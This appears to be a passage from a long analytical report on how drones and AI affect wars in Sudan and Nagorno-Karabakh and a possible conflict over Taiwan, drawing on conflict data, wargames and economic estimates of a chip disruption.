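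The RSF had no aircraft in 2023, but this hardly slowed it. Its fighters sheltered from air strikes in residential districts, and by the end of the year they held four of Darfur's five state capitals. The army began to recover in early 2024, after it acquired Iranian Mohajer-6 drones, which can watch an area for about twelve hours and carry two guided missiles. Starting in March 2024, it retook much of Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, and in January 2025 it retook the city of Wad Madani. The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, partly blamed Iranian drones for the loss of Wad Madani, and said his men would get used to drones as they had to warplanes. Turkish drones then helped the army retake Khartoum in 2025, according to a US military magazine cited in *‘You cannot hide from a drone strike’* (Princewill, 2026).

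These drones typically reach about 200 kilometres from their base. El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, is around 800 kilometres from Khartoum, so the army could use the drones over the cities of central Sudan but not against the RSF's bases and supply lines in the west.

### Where the RSF got its drones

In 2023 and 2024 together, the army carried out about 407 drone attacks and the RSF 22. In 2025 the army carried out about 270 and the RSF 201, according to figures from the conflict monitor ACLED in El País' *La batalla por los cielos redefine la guerra en Sudán* (2026). The army thus went from carrying out about 18 times as many attacks as the RSF to about 1.3 times as many.

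The RSF's most important drones are Chinese-designed FH-95s and CH-95s, each about the size of a small aircraft. El País reports that a factory in Serbia made at least some of them and that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) probably supplied them. The UAE denies supplying them. ACLED's *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026) describes a supply network that runs through Ethiopia, South Sudan, Chad, Libya, the Central African Republic and the Somali region of Puntland. The army gets its drones from Turkey, Iran, Egypt and Russia.

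Foreigners also seem to fly some of the RSF's drones. Ukrainian, Spanish and Colombian operators have worked with RSF units since mid-2025, according to ACLED data in The National's *Sudan's war becomes drone-driven tech race with civilians caught in the crossfire* (2026). The RSF's advantage therefore depends heavily on its sponsors, who can withdraw their support. The army's supply is no more secure. Arab Center Washington DC reports that Saudi Arabia agreed to finance the army's $1.5 billion purchase of drones and air defences from Pakistan, then apparently pulled out in early 2026.

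The RSF won its most important victory of 2025 in late October, when it took El Fasher, the army's last city in Darfur, after a siege of about 18 months. *Drones are Making Sudan’s War Even Deadlier for Civilians* (Khaled, 2026) reports that at least 6,000 people died there in three days. The RSF also captured Bara, in the central region of Kordofan, and on 1 December it completed its conquest of West Kordofan. In early February 2026 the army broke the sieges of two cities in South Kordofan. In late March the RSF and an allied rebel group opened another front by taking the town of Kurmuk, near the Ethiopian border.

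By June the RSF had gathered a large force around El Obeid, the army's main base in Kordofan, and was bombarding the city with drones. The ground assault that observers expected hadn't come by late July. ACLED's *Where is Sudan’s frontline moving next?* (2026) gives two reasons. The army's allies attacked in Darfur, so the RSF had to send troops there, and the army got much better at stopping drones.

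### How many drones get through

Arab Center Washington DC reports that the army has intercepted drones in about 13% of engagements and the RSF in 2.3%, but gives no period or method for these figures. At those rates, about 87 of every 100 RSF drones get through, compared with 98 of every 100 army drones. The difference is small for drones that blow up on their targets, since they are lost either way.

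A loss rate of 13% per flight would be high for drones that are supposed to come back. At that rate, an RSF drone would last about eight flights on average, compared with about 43 for an army drone with a loss rate of 2.3%. Turkey's TB2 sells for $2 million to $5 million. If the RSF's large drones cost about the same, it would lose an average of $260,000 to $650,000 in aircraft per flight.

An older count is very different. ACLED found that only 12 of 56 RSF drone missions hit their targets in the first eleven months of 2024, so 79% failed. Some of the failed drones may have crashed or lost their signal, and a count of interceptions could leave those out. The RSF also used mostly small drones in 2024. Its newer ones normally fly too high for shoulder-fired missiles, so the army may have shot down a smaller share once they arrived.

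The army's defences also vary from place to place. At El Obeid, where it added jammers and began using its own drones to bring down the RSF's, it intercepted three of five RSF drones in July 2026. Five drones are too few to give a reliable rate, but ACLED thinks losing such valuable aircraft persuaded the RSF to attack other cities instead.

### The civilian toll

The UN Human Rights Office confirmed that 2,230 civilians were killed in Sudan between January and October 2026, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). More than 1,630 of them, or 73%, died in drone strikes. In the first half of the year, the office documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets, 17 on fuel tankers and depots, and 16 on health facilities, with some places hit more than once. The true toll is probably much higher, because the office counts only deaths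 it can verify.

Drones killed at least 1,120 civilians from January to June, about 187 a month, according to UN figures in Shorouk. From July to October they killed about 520, or 130 a month. The toll may have fallen partly because the RSF scaled back its strikes for several weeks under international pressure. The Straits Times' *Sudan's RSF steps up deadly drone attacks on frontline cities* (2026) reports that the RSF had resumed them by September.

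Drones account for a much smaller share of the deaths in the war as a whole. ACLED counted 2,670 people killed by drones in 2025, including fighters, up nearly 600% from 2024. That implies about 380 deaths in 2024 and roughly 3,000 over the two years, which is about 5% of the 59,000 deaths that ACLED had recorded in the war by April 2026. ACLED considers the 59,000 figure an undercount, and other estimates run to 150,000 or even 400,000.

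### Sudan in late 2026

The army has had the upper hand since the summer. It began an offensive in July, and in the first half of November it and its allies retook more than 30 towns and villages in Kordofan, according to The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026). By 17 November they had reportedly come within about 60 kilometres of Al Nuhud, a major RSF-held city. Ali Mahmoud Ali, ACLED's Sudan analyst, said that defections among RSF commanders were weakening the group and that the army might advance as far as Darfur. In the south-east, though, the RSF was still making small gains, according to Hendawi's *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin* (2026).

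There was no sign of a truce in November. The RSF had publicly accepted a truce proposal a year earlier, but the army didn't sign it. The Rio Times' *Sudan Army Claims New Gains in Kordofan* (2026) reports that on 8 November bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a ceasefire by the end of the year at 8%.

### Did drones prolong Sudan's war?

*Sabotage from Afar* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by the peace-negotiation adviser Zaid Al-Ali, argues that drones let the RSF survive the loss of Khartoum and hit the army's airbases. Without them, Al-Ali writes, the RSF would have been a light infantry force in open country, exposed to the army's air strikes.

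This is plausible, but the RSF had conquered most of Darfur with hardly any drones. Its sponsors also supplied artillery, vehicles and fighters, which might have kept it going even without drones. Drones had earlier helped the army in the same way, as it was losing ground until it received Iranian ones. Foreign governments have twice helped the losing side recover, the army in 2024 and the RSF in 2025. That has probably prolonged the war, though nobody knows by how much. Civil wars often last five years or more anyway, and Sudan's has lasted less than four.

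Al-Ali also thinks drones make peace talks harder. Mediators often assume that enemies negotiate seriously once neither can win and both are suffering. Al-Ali argues that drones reduce the suffering, because the two sides need fewer soldiers at the front and foreign sponsors risk none of their own people. This is convincing for the sponsors but weaker for the combatants, since Russia and Ukraine use far more drones than anyone in Sudan and still lose enormous numbers of soldiers.

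Drones have been much less useful for winning. A retired Sudanese air force officer told The National in July that neither side could use them to gain a clear edge. Al-Monitor's *RSF turns to drones, new fronts as Sudan battlefield pressure grows* (2026) interprets the RSF's drone attacks that summer partly as a sign that the group was struggling to mount ground offensives. RSF drones didn't stop the army's advance in the autumn either.

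### Nagorno-Karabakh: money, drones and old air defences

Armenian forces won the first war over Nagorno-Karabakh, which ended in 1994, and kept the region and seven surrounding districts. Oil and gas then made Azerbaijan much richer. By 2020 its population, economy and military budget were at least three times Armenia's. So Armenia was the lagging actor in total resources, and its local advantage was the ground it held, much of it mountainous and fortified over 26 years.

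Azerbaijan bought TB2 drones from Turkey and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target. Armenia's air defences were mostly old Soviet systems designed to shoot down larger and faster aircraft. An air-defence crew also gives away its position when it switches on its radar. Azerbaijan exploited this by turning Soviet-era crop dusters into unmanned decoys, according to *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025). When Armenian crews switched on their radars in response, Azerbaijan located and destroyed the batteries.

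TB2s could then stay over the front for hours, out of reach of shoulder-fired missiles. Operators attacked tanks and guns with the drones' missiles or passed their positions to the artillery. Schwartz and colleagues write that the TB2s destroyed $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed the same figure during the war, so it may be too high. Even half that amount would buy 100 to 250 TB2s.

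Azerbaijan still needed soldiers to take the ground. Its army broke through in the south, where the land is flatter. In early November its infantry captured the hilltop town of Shusha in close fighting, where drones could do little. Armenia accepted a ceasefire within days.

The effect of the drones is hard to separate from the effect of the money that bought them. Azerbaijan also had more artillery and strong support from Turkey, and it might have won without drones. But it was already much richer than Armenia in April 2016, when four days of fighting barely moved the front. The 2016 attack was far smaller, so this comparison is only suggestive. Drones probably gave Azerbaijan a quick victory in what could have been a slow, bloody attack on prepared positions.

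The ceasefire left part of Nagorno-Karabakh in Armenian hands, with about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers to guard it. The peacekeepers were now the Armenians' main local advantage, but that advantage lasted less than three years. Russia was busy in Ukraine when Azerbaijan attacked again on 19 September 2023, after blocking the only road from Armenia for months. The peacekeepers didn't stop the attack, and the local Armenian authorities surrendered within a day. More than 100,000 people, almost the entire Armenian population, fled. The region's self-declared republic dissolved itself on 1 January 2024. In August 2025, Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace treaty.

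The second offensive was so short partly because both sides had learned from the 2020 war who would win, which fits Wagner's view that battles reveal strength. The territorial dispute ended because one side lost everything it had been fighting for, including its home.

### The argument that drones make civil wars longer

Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones make civil wars more likely to start, draw in foreign governments, and make the wars last longer. Rebels who could never afford a multimillion-dollar helicopter can buy commercial drones for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Foreign governments can supply or fly drones without risking their own soldiers. In their account, wars last longer partly because foreign intervention tends to prolong them, and partly because an army under constant observation struggles to surprise its enemy or advance. Between 2018 and 2023, the number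 of states that used drones rose from 16 to 40, and the number of non-state groups that launched drone attacks rose from 6 to 91.

Drones can still bring a quick victory, according to the article, if one side has few of them, lacks effective air defences or doesn't disperse and hide its troops properly. The article's main example is Nagorno-Karabakh, although that was a war between states. In eastern Congo, Rwandan drones helped the M23 rebels capture the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025, so foreign drones can speed up a rebel advance as well as prevent a defeat. Governments can also use drones to detect a rebellion early, though this may fail. A Congolese drone strike in January 2024 killed M23's intelligence chief but didn't stop the uprising.

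Kurtz and colleagues are more sceptical that drones change much. In their view, large combat drones give one side a clear strategic advantage only if its enemy has neither drones nor the means to shoot them down, fights in the open, and has nowhere to hide. These conditions rarely occur together in Africa. In Mali only the government has such drones, and it more than doubled its strikes to 48 in a year, but the insurgents scatter and mix with civilians, and there is little sign that the balance of power has changed.

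Chad comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Rebels there have to drive long distances from neighbouring countries, and those coming from Libya must cross more than a thousand kilometres of open desert. Since 2023 the government has had Turkish drones that can attack them on the way. If the drones discourage rebels from setting out, they have prevented a civil war instead of making one more likely.

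Schwartz and colleagues support their argument with examples and counts of drone users, but they don't test statistically whether wars with drones last longer. Simply comparing wars with and without drones would be misleading. A war that ends in six weeks leaves little time for drones to arrive, so wars with drones would last longer on average even if drones had no effect. Foreign governments also tend to send drones to sides that already receive their money and weapons, and that support could prolong a war even without drones. A fair test would have to compare similar wars at the same stage, before and after drones arrived, and account for wars that are still going on.

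Judging by these cases, the argument is strongest when both sides can replace their drones, because each can then recover from a setback, as in Sudan. When only one side has good drones and the other can't hide, the war may be short.

### How much of this is AI

Most of the large drones in these wars depend on human operators. A TB2's operators watch its video from a ground station up to 150 kilometres away and decide when to fire. The RSF needs foreign crews because its drones don't fly and fight by themselves. Israeli loitering munitions can home in on radar signals without a pilot, but that requires a sensor and simple rules, not a trained AI model.

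Al-Ali writes that many drones can operate fully autonomously, but gives no example from Sudan. A Sudanese rights group told the Associated Press that some drones there can distinguish targets visually, but a human operator with a camera can do that too. AI may help with navigation or with sorting video, but the advantages in both wars are easy to explain without it.

More autonomy would matter most where radio links or a shortage of trained crews limit drone use. Both sides in Sudan use Chinese-made jammers, which work less well against drones that can guide themselves to a target. A drone that didn't need a pilot could search for trucks along supply routes beyond radio range. If the RSF no longer needed foreign crews, it would depend less on its sponsors, but they could intervene with even less risk of exposure.

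Autonomy would probably help less against guerrillas like those in Mali. Software can search far more video than people can, but it still has to tell an insurgent from a farmer. The same problem makes autonomy dangerous in Sudan, where drones already hit markets and civilian vehicles even though people choose the targets.

### Do small wars spread military AI?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that researchers pay too little attention to wars that aren't between great powers. They examine whether such wars make a great-power war, catastrophic terrorism or a loss of human control over AI more likely. They find the strongest evidence for the link to great-power war and treat the link to loss of control as the most speculative.

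Small wars could lead to great-power war by serving as testing grounds. Armies develop AI weapons faster in combat, allies and armed groups copy them, and rival powers then feel they have to keep up. Kempkey and colleagues call the faster development and spread close to certain. Software in Ukraine flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage, and Iran has used lessons from Ukraine to improve drones that it later gave to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

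Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. Their model multiplies three things: how often great powers have crises, how often a crisis leads to war, and a factor for how much small wars destabilise relations between great powers. If there are two crises a decade and each has a 2% chance of leading to war, the risk is about 4% a decade. If small wars raise that risk by a quarter, it becomes 5%. They don't estimate the third factor, and judge only that it is somewhat likely to rise and that the increase may be modest.

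They caution that cheap drones may favour defenders, which would make attacking less tempting. They add that arms races don't reliably cause wars, and that governments might have spent the same money on AI weapons anyway. All of their conclusions assume that smaller states and armed groups will get access to highly capable AI.

Their best evidence comes from Ukraine, which they count as a non-great-power conflict even though Russia is fighting in it. Sudan would be a better test of whether small wars spread military AI, and so far the war there has mainly spread drones. Mexican drug cartels are a similar case. Their drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but Kempkey and colleagues note that the cartels have so far gained human skill from war zones, not AI.

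Kempkey and colleagues also take seriously the objection that dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They reply that the danger was often high, and that the superpowers contained it partly because their leaders had hours to make decisions. AI could leave future leaders with much less time.

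## The Taiwan Strait: regional strength against a global lead

China claims Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people, and has not ruled out taking it by force. No war has broken out, so the evidence comes from force counts, wargames and economic models, which are weaker guides than the record of a real campaign.

China trails the United States in total compute and in how much force it can send far from home. Taiwan trails China in almost everything except its location and its chip industry. It lies roughly 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast and makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*.

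### Forces near the strait

In 2024 the United States spent almost $1 trillion on its armed forces, about three times the usual estimate for China and sixty times what Taiwan spent. Its navy has 11 aircraft carriers to China's three. Near Taiwan, however, China has more vessels. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 370 warships and submarines, nearly all based on its own coast, while the US Seventh Fleet, which covers the western Pacific, usually has 50 to 70. China could start a war with five to seven times as many vessels in the region as the United States, though American ships are larger on average, more could arrive within weeks, and Japan might join the American side.

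The Pentagon counts about 420,000 Chinese soldiers in the regions facing Taiwan, while Taiwan's army has roughly 100,000. But China's landing ships can carry only a small part of that force across the strait at a time, so the ships matter more than the number of soldiers. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* argues that if China can keep landing fresh troops, it will eventually defeat Taiwan, possibly in less than ten weeks.

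Forward bases, Boulding's remedy for distance, work less well against an enemy with many accurate missiles. Walton and Patt, two analysts at the Hudson Institute, write that China can attack American forces as they gradually arrive, and again on their airfields. Moving to bases further back leaves fewer aircraft over Taiwan. A fighter that flies at 800 km/h from Okinawa, about 600 kilometres away, needs 45 minutes each way. If it spends an hour over Taiwan and four hours on the ground between flights, about 15 of every 100 aircraft are over Taiwan at any moment. From Guam, 2,700 kilometres away, only 8 or 9 are. Under Lanchester's square law, that group has less than a third of the fighting strength of the one from Okinawa.

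The air force could also spread its aircraft over more bases. In a 2025 study described by Asia Times, Travis Sharp found that this helps aircraft survive but reduces the number of flights, because ground support becomes less efficient.

China's regional advantage is therefore large, but it comes from geography, shipyards and missiles. AI has hardly contributed to it.

### Wargames of an invasion

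The best-known public wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is now mainly of historical interest. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran the game 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They set it in 2026, and each turn covered three and a half days. Most games stopped after three or four weeks of game time. The designers decided battles using either the results of comparable past operations or the probability that a given weapon destroys its target.

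In simulated invasions of Taiwan, China usually failed to take the island, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and thousands of people, according to the summary quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Taiwan lost when it fought alone. Responsible Statecraft (2023) highlights the warning that there is no "Ukraine model" for Taiwan, because the United States couldn't just send supplies and would have to send its own forces into combat immediately.

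The designers deliberately varied the assumptions from optimistic to very pessimistic, so the share of the 24 runs that China won depends on how many pessimistic ones they chose to play and is not an estimate of its odds in a real war. The games also stopped after about a month, so they can't show how long such a war would last. The United States has since fired about two-thirds of its Patriot interceptors in the war with Iran, so its bases might do worse now.

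A newer wargame suggests that the United States could run short of aircraft even if the invasion fails. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* describes two teams with different mixes of American aircraft. One team failed because China could keep moving reinforcements within its own borders. The other might have stopped the invasion, partly through strategic strikes. Neither team could have kept fighting for long at the rate it was losing aircraft.

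### Wargames of a blockade

China may not need to land troops on Taiwan if it can blockade the island. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports on 26 war games of a blockade that begins in 2028. China orders every ship bound for Taiwan to stop first at a Chinese port for inspection, and Taiwan resists. In 21 games, the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate. China's options ranged from boarding ships with its coast guard, to using submarines and mines, to attacking Taiwan and American bases. In the other five, the players could escalate as they liked.

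A model then estimated how the cargo that got through affected Taiwan's economy each week. Food was not a problem, but natural gas ran out after about 10 days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal ran out after 7 weeks and oil after 20.

Taiwan could defeat a blockade enforced only by China's coast guard. In scenarios with submarines and mines, it lost 40% of inbound ships, even with its military making a maximum effort and the United States resupplying it with munitions. If every voyage carried that risk, only about 22 of 100 ships would survive three trips. When American forces joined the fight, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, often with huge losses.

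The blockade also harmed China. Casualties ran into the thousands even at low levels of escalation, and China's losses were often higher than America's. Two of the five free games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Five games are too few to estimate how often that would happen, but the players escalated despite their reluctance, usually in small steps that each looked like a response to the other side.

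### A wargame with undersea drones

Neither CSIS series was built to compare forces with and without AI. A smaller Atlantic Council game, held over two days in November 2025, comes closer. It tested submarine drones with a range of more than 1,000 kilometres. *Aquatic Tiger* reports that the drones were promising for surveillance before a war, for dealing with mines and for attacking in swarms at narrow passages, but vulnerable in the strait itself, which is shallow and confined. The players judged them useful but not decisive, and only if they were deployed in large numbers and planned for well in advance.

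AI matters more for these drones than for almost any other weapon in this case. Radio signals hardly penetrate seawater, and a submarine drone that surfaces for instructions reveals its position, so it has to navigate and recognise ships on its own. But a single two-day game can't show how well the software would do that.

### RAND's four competitions, applied to the strait

The RAND report by Burdette and six co-authors divides warfare into four competitions and analyzes how AI would change each. Its reasoning applies to both sides of the Taiwan Strait, although the report doesn't simulate a war over Taiwan.

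The competition between quantity and quality is the source of the earlier example, in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 far more lethal ones. But the model assumes that every aircraft reaches the fight. Another advantage of robotic aircraft is that they can be stored for years, like missiles.

Near Taiwan, not every aircraft would reach the fight. In RAND's example, the 300 expensive drones would draw with 900 cheap ones. If missiles kept half of the 300 on the ground, the remaining 150 would draw with only 450. A force of a few excellent aircraft on exposed airfields is therefore vulnerable. The experimental Valkyrie, on which RAND bases its estimate for a cheap robotic fighter, would be less exposed because it can take off from a rail without a runway. But China has the world's largest manufacturing industry and dominates the market for small drones, so a contest between large numbers of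 cheap drones may suit China even better than it suits the United States.

Taiwan can't build more than China, but it may not have to, because its task is to destroy ships, which take years to replace. Its success would depend on coordination as much as on the number of drones. Suppose 200 ships cross the strait, each can stop 20 drones, and five hits disable one. Taiwan would then need 5,000 drones arriving together to disable the whole fleet. If they arrive in five daily waves of 1,000, each ship faces five drones a day and stops them all, provided it can reload overnight.

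RAND considers AI at least as likely to obscure the battlefield as to make it transparent, according to ScienceBlog, because militaries can also use AI for deception. The "fog of war machines" RAND describes would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic and time movements for gaps in satellite coverage. Combining data from many sensors is also NP-hard, according to RAND's report, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

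That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because computers routinely find good answers to many NP-hard problems, either because the hardest cases are rare or because an approximate answer will do. The practical issue is how many decoys the hider needs. Suppose Taiwan has 100 missile launchers and 900 decoys. If China can't tell them apart, it needs ten missiles for every launcher it hits. If its software correctly identifies 90% of the launchers and mislabels 10% of the decoys as launchers, it needs only two. Taiwan would then need 8,100 decoys, nine times as many, to restore the old ratio. It might be able to afford that many inflatable decoys, but not that many with engines.

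Taiwan can hide its launchers in mountains and cities, while an invasion fleet has to cross open water. American ships and airfields are also hard to hide. China is nevertheless preparing to deceive its enemies' software. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes training in "counter-AI warfare", in which Chinese troops change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and feed false data to the enemy's systems.

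RAND expects militaries to keep mission command as they adopt AI. Under this system, senior officers set the goal and local units decide how to reach it. The system exists because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't, and better software doesn't change that.

Mission command would be a bigger change for China, whose military traditionally controls its units from the centre. A separate study that RAND summarised in a newsletter concludes that a Chinese move to mission command could dramatically change a war with the United States. It could also make Chinese units more aggressive and less coordinated in a crisis. Taiwan is practising for isolation, and *Taiwan launches major war games to test command flexibility* (Lee, 2026) reports that its August exercises tested how well commanders could improvise. ABC News' *Taiwan’s military drills suggest deeper alignment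 with the U.S* (2026) also notes the emphasis on resilience over displays of new weapons.

Cyber attackers now need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. RAND thinks AI could shift this balance towards defence by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. However, an attacker who takes over the defender's AI system gains a way into the whole network. Much of the software that runs ports and power stations is also old, so better new code would take time to protect them. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a CSIS exercise in July in which members of Congress practised responding to AI-enabled Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. The exercise doesn't show how much damage such attacks would do.

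### Distant compute and cut links

The United States has far more data-centre compute than China, but most of it is thousands of kilometres from Taiwan. Undersea cables carry nearly all of the island's international data traffic, and ships can cut them. In February 2023 the two cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands broke within days of each other, and residents had very little internet for about 50 days. Satellites would replace part of the lost capacity, though China could jam them.

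How much this matters depends on the amount of data that has to be sent. Over a poor connection of 10 kilobits a second, a 10-megabyte image takes more than two hours to send. A message of about one kilobyte, giving a target's type and position, takes less than a second. An army that expects bad links should therefore put small models next to its cameras and send only their results. It can also keep a large model on the island. A server with eight data-centre chips can run one and needs about 10 kilowatts, which a diesel generator on a truck can supply.

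Distant compute is still valuable before a war, when engineers train models and planners study years of satellite images. During the war, it can help American headquarters outside the region and support hacking. But it makes little difference to a drone crew on a Taiwanese beach, except through any software updates that reach the crew.

China's own data centres have fibre connections to the coast, which offsets part of its disadvantage in total compute. But its drones would need radio links across the strait, which Taiwan could jam. Both sides therefore have reasons to put more AI on the weapons themselves.

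Taiwan has also begun to test how civilians would cope. On 10 August the government deliberately slowed mobile internet in central Taiwan, though cash machines and traffic lights kept working, according to Portal Obronny's *Tajwan przygotowuje się na inwazję*. A real blockade would be harsher because natural gas, which supplies roughly half of Taiwan's electricity, would run out long before anyone repaired the cables.

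### What China's military does with AI models

Public evidence of how China's military uses AI models comes mostly from research papers, patents and tenders. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers at military institutes had used Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to build an intelligence analysis tool called ChatBIT. In 2025, Reuters found a dozen military tenders that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also reported a university team's claim that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

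That would be 3,600 times as fast, but we can't judge the quality of the assessments from their speed. Likewise, a tender is evidence of what an army wants to buy, not of what its soldiers use. The examples do show that China's military can work with models it didn't pay to train and can run on a modest number of chips, so its smaller share of the world's compute is not much of an obstacle to this kind of work.

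Lack of combat experience may be a bigger problem. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and has nothing like Ukraine's collection of combat footage. Taiwan has the same problem. Shu Hsiao-huang of the Institute for National Defense and Security Research in Taiwan told The New York Times that Taiwan's army will find it very hard to change because it has not been through a war.

### The American and Taiwanese drone plans

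Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the region, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape", with drones that would make an invasion miserable for a month and give the rest of the American military time to arrive. The plan therefore aims for a local and temporary advantage.

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a Pentagon programme that she promised would deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Congress and the Pentagon provided about $500 million a year for it. By the deadline in August 2025, it had reportedly delivered only hundreds of drones. Some types were unreliable or too expensive to buy in bulk, and software that could direct different makers' drones as one swarm proved difficult to develop. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new group for autonomous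 warfare.

Replicator sped up some purchases, but hundreds of drones would not slow an invasion for long. A later effort, Drone Dominance, aims for much larger numbers of small attack drones. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that drones in such numbers could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. But small drones fly a few dozen kilometres at most, so they could not reach the fighting from Guam, and China could stop ships from bringing them once the war had begun. The United States would have to station them on or near Taiwan in peacetime, which China would see as a provocation.

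Taiwan aims to produce 100,000 drones a month by 2030, about half for export. Portal Obronny also reports that Taiwan's military plans to acquire more than 210,000 aerial and naval drones. Ukraine would make that many in about 15 days at its 2025 rate of nearly five million a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Ukraine defends a front of more than 1,000 kilometres and Taiwan has relatively few beaches where an army could land. But a drone that can sink a ship far offshore costs much more than an FPV drone, and the total doesn't show how many of the ship-sinking kind Taiwan will have.

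General Huang Wen-chi of Taiwan's defence ministry admits that the island started relatively late with drones. In September its forces held their first joint exercise with several types of attack drones (The Straits Times, *Taiwan holds first joint drill using multiple attack drones in modernisation push*, 2026). Taiwan exported $115 million worth of drones in the first quarter of 2026. Many of them reach Ukraine through the Czech Republic, so Taiwanese companies can learn from combat in a way the Taiwanese army cannot.

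### Who loses more if the chips stop

Taiwan's other local advantage is its chip factories. Many Taiwanese see them as a "silicon shield" that makes an attack too damaging for China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its model uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to trace a chip shortage from the factory that needs chips for its vans to the delivery company that needs the vans. China is probably more exposed because it makes so much of the world's electronics.

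Bloomberg Economics has published figures that allow a rough check, which Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026) reports.

| First-year fall in GDP | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 10.2% | 5% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| China's loss divided by the US loss | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The ratios agree well with Epoch AI's, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because Bloomberg also used input-output data. Bloomberg's figures also include the effects of trade barriers and a financial crash, as well as missing chips. A more recent Bloomberg estimate, reported in Insurance Journal (2026), puts the worldwide cost of a US–China war at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of global GDP, in the first year. The Institute for Economics and Peace is less pessimistic about a blockade, and its website, Vision of Humanity, gives a fall of 2.8% for the world, about 7% for China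 and nearly 40% for Taiwan.

A war over Taiwan could damage China's economy more than America's and still narrow America's lead in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* points out that this lead depends on Taiwanese suppliers. Even chips made in the United States go to Taiwan for packaging, the last step of production. A war would stop most of the growth in American compute. China would lose less of its AI industry, because export controls already keep it from buying Taiwan's best chips. Lawfare argues that those controls may therefore be weakening the silicon shield.

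American chipmakers also depend on China. More than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy comes from China, which has about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). If China cut these off as well, moving chip factories to Arizona would not fully protect the United States.

### Would stronger denial prevent a war?

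Denial means making an attack fail rather than threatening to punish the attacker afterwards. Drones, mines and missiles on Taiwan would make a landing less likely to succeed. China's missiles make it harder for US forces to get close. If both sides' weapons improve, neither side may be able to use the surface of the strait safely.

This favours Taiwan in deterring an invasion, because only the invader has to use the strait. US intelligence judges that China has no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed date for unification. Experts who spoke to The New York Times said China's army wasn't yet strong enough for an easy invasion and that purges of its commanders had made it less ready. Denial may be part of the reason, and so may caution about the economy, but nobody outside the leadership in Beijing can tell how much each matters.

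Taiwan's plans could also tempt China to attack before they are complete. Suppose China puts its chance of success at 40% now and 25% once Taiwan has its drones. If the change came all at once, then under Powell's condition China would do better to fight now unless the war destroyed more than about 13% of what is at stake. If the chance fell in four equal yearly steps, destruction of about 4% would be enough to make waiting better each year. One advantage of the slow progress of both drone programmes is therefore that it weakens China's incentive to attack early.

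A blockade is harder for Taiwan to counter than an invasion, because China needs only to keep merchant ships away. Mutual denial can keep an army off Taiwan's beaches, but it doesn't bring gas tankers into its ports. Cancian notes that defences against the two threats must be funded from the same money. Mines and land-based missiles suit defence against an invasion, while convoys need surface ships and aircraft. If Taiwan spends most of its budget on drones to stop a landing, China may choose a blockade instead. More gas storage and tankers would help Taiwan hold out as much as another hundred thousand drones would.

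If war came anyway, stronger denial would probably make it longer. China would struggle to land troops and the United States to break through, but both could keep building cheap weapons at home, where their nuclear weapons deter invasion. Unlike Ukraine, though, Taiwan would be limited by its fuel supply. Without convoys, it might have to give in within months, even if its army were undefeated.

The most likely effect is a continued standoff. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* argues on economic grounds that the status quo is nobody's ideal but the alternatives are worse for everyone. Better denial adds a military reason to wait, but it doesn't settle who should govern Taiwan, so all three governments have to keep funding deterrence. The AI race may also give both powers more reason to compete over Taiwan. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the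 Taiwan Crisis* explains that AI makes Taiwan's chips more important to both, while tension over Taiwan can change how AI develops.

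## Chinese AI developers: competing with a small share of the world's compute

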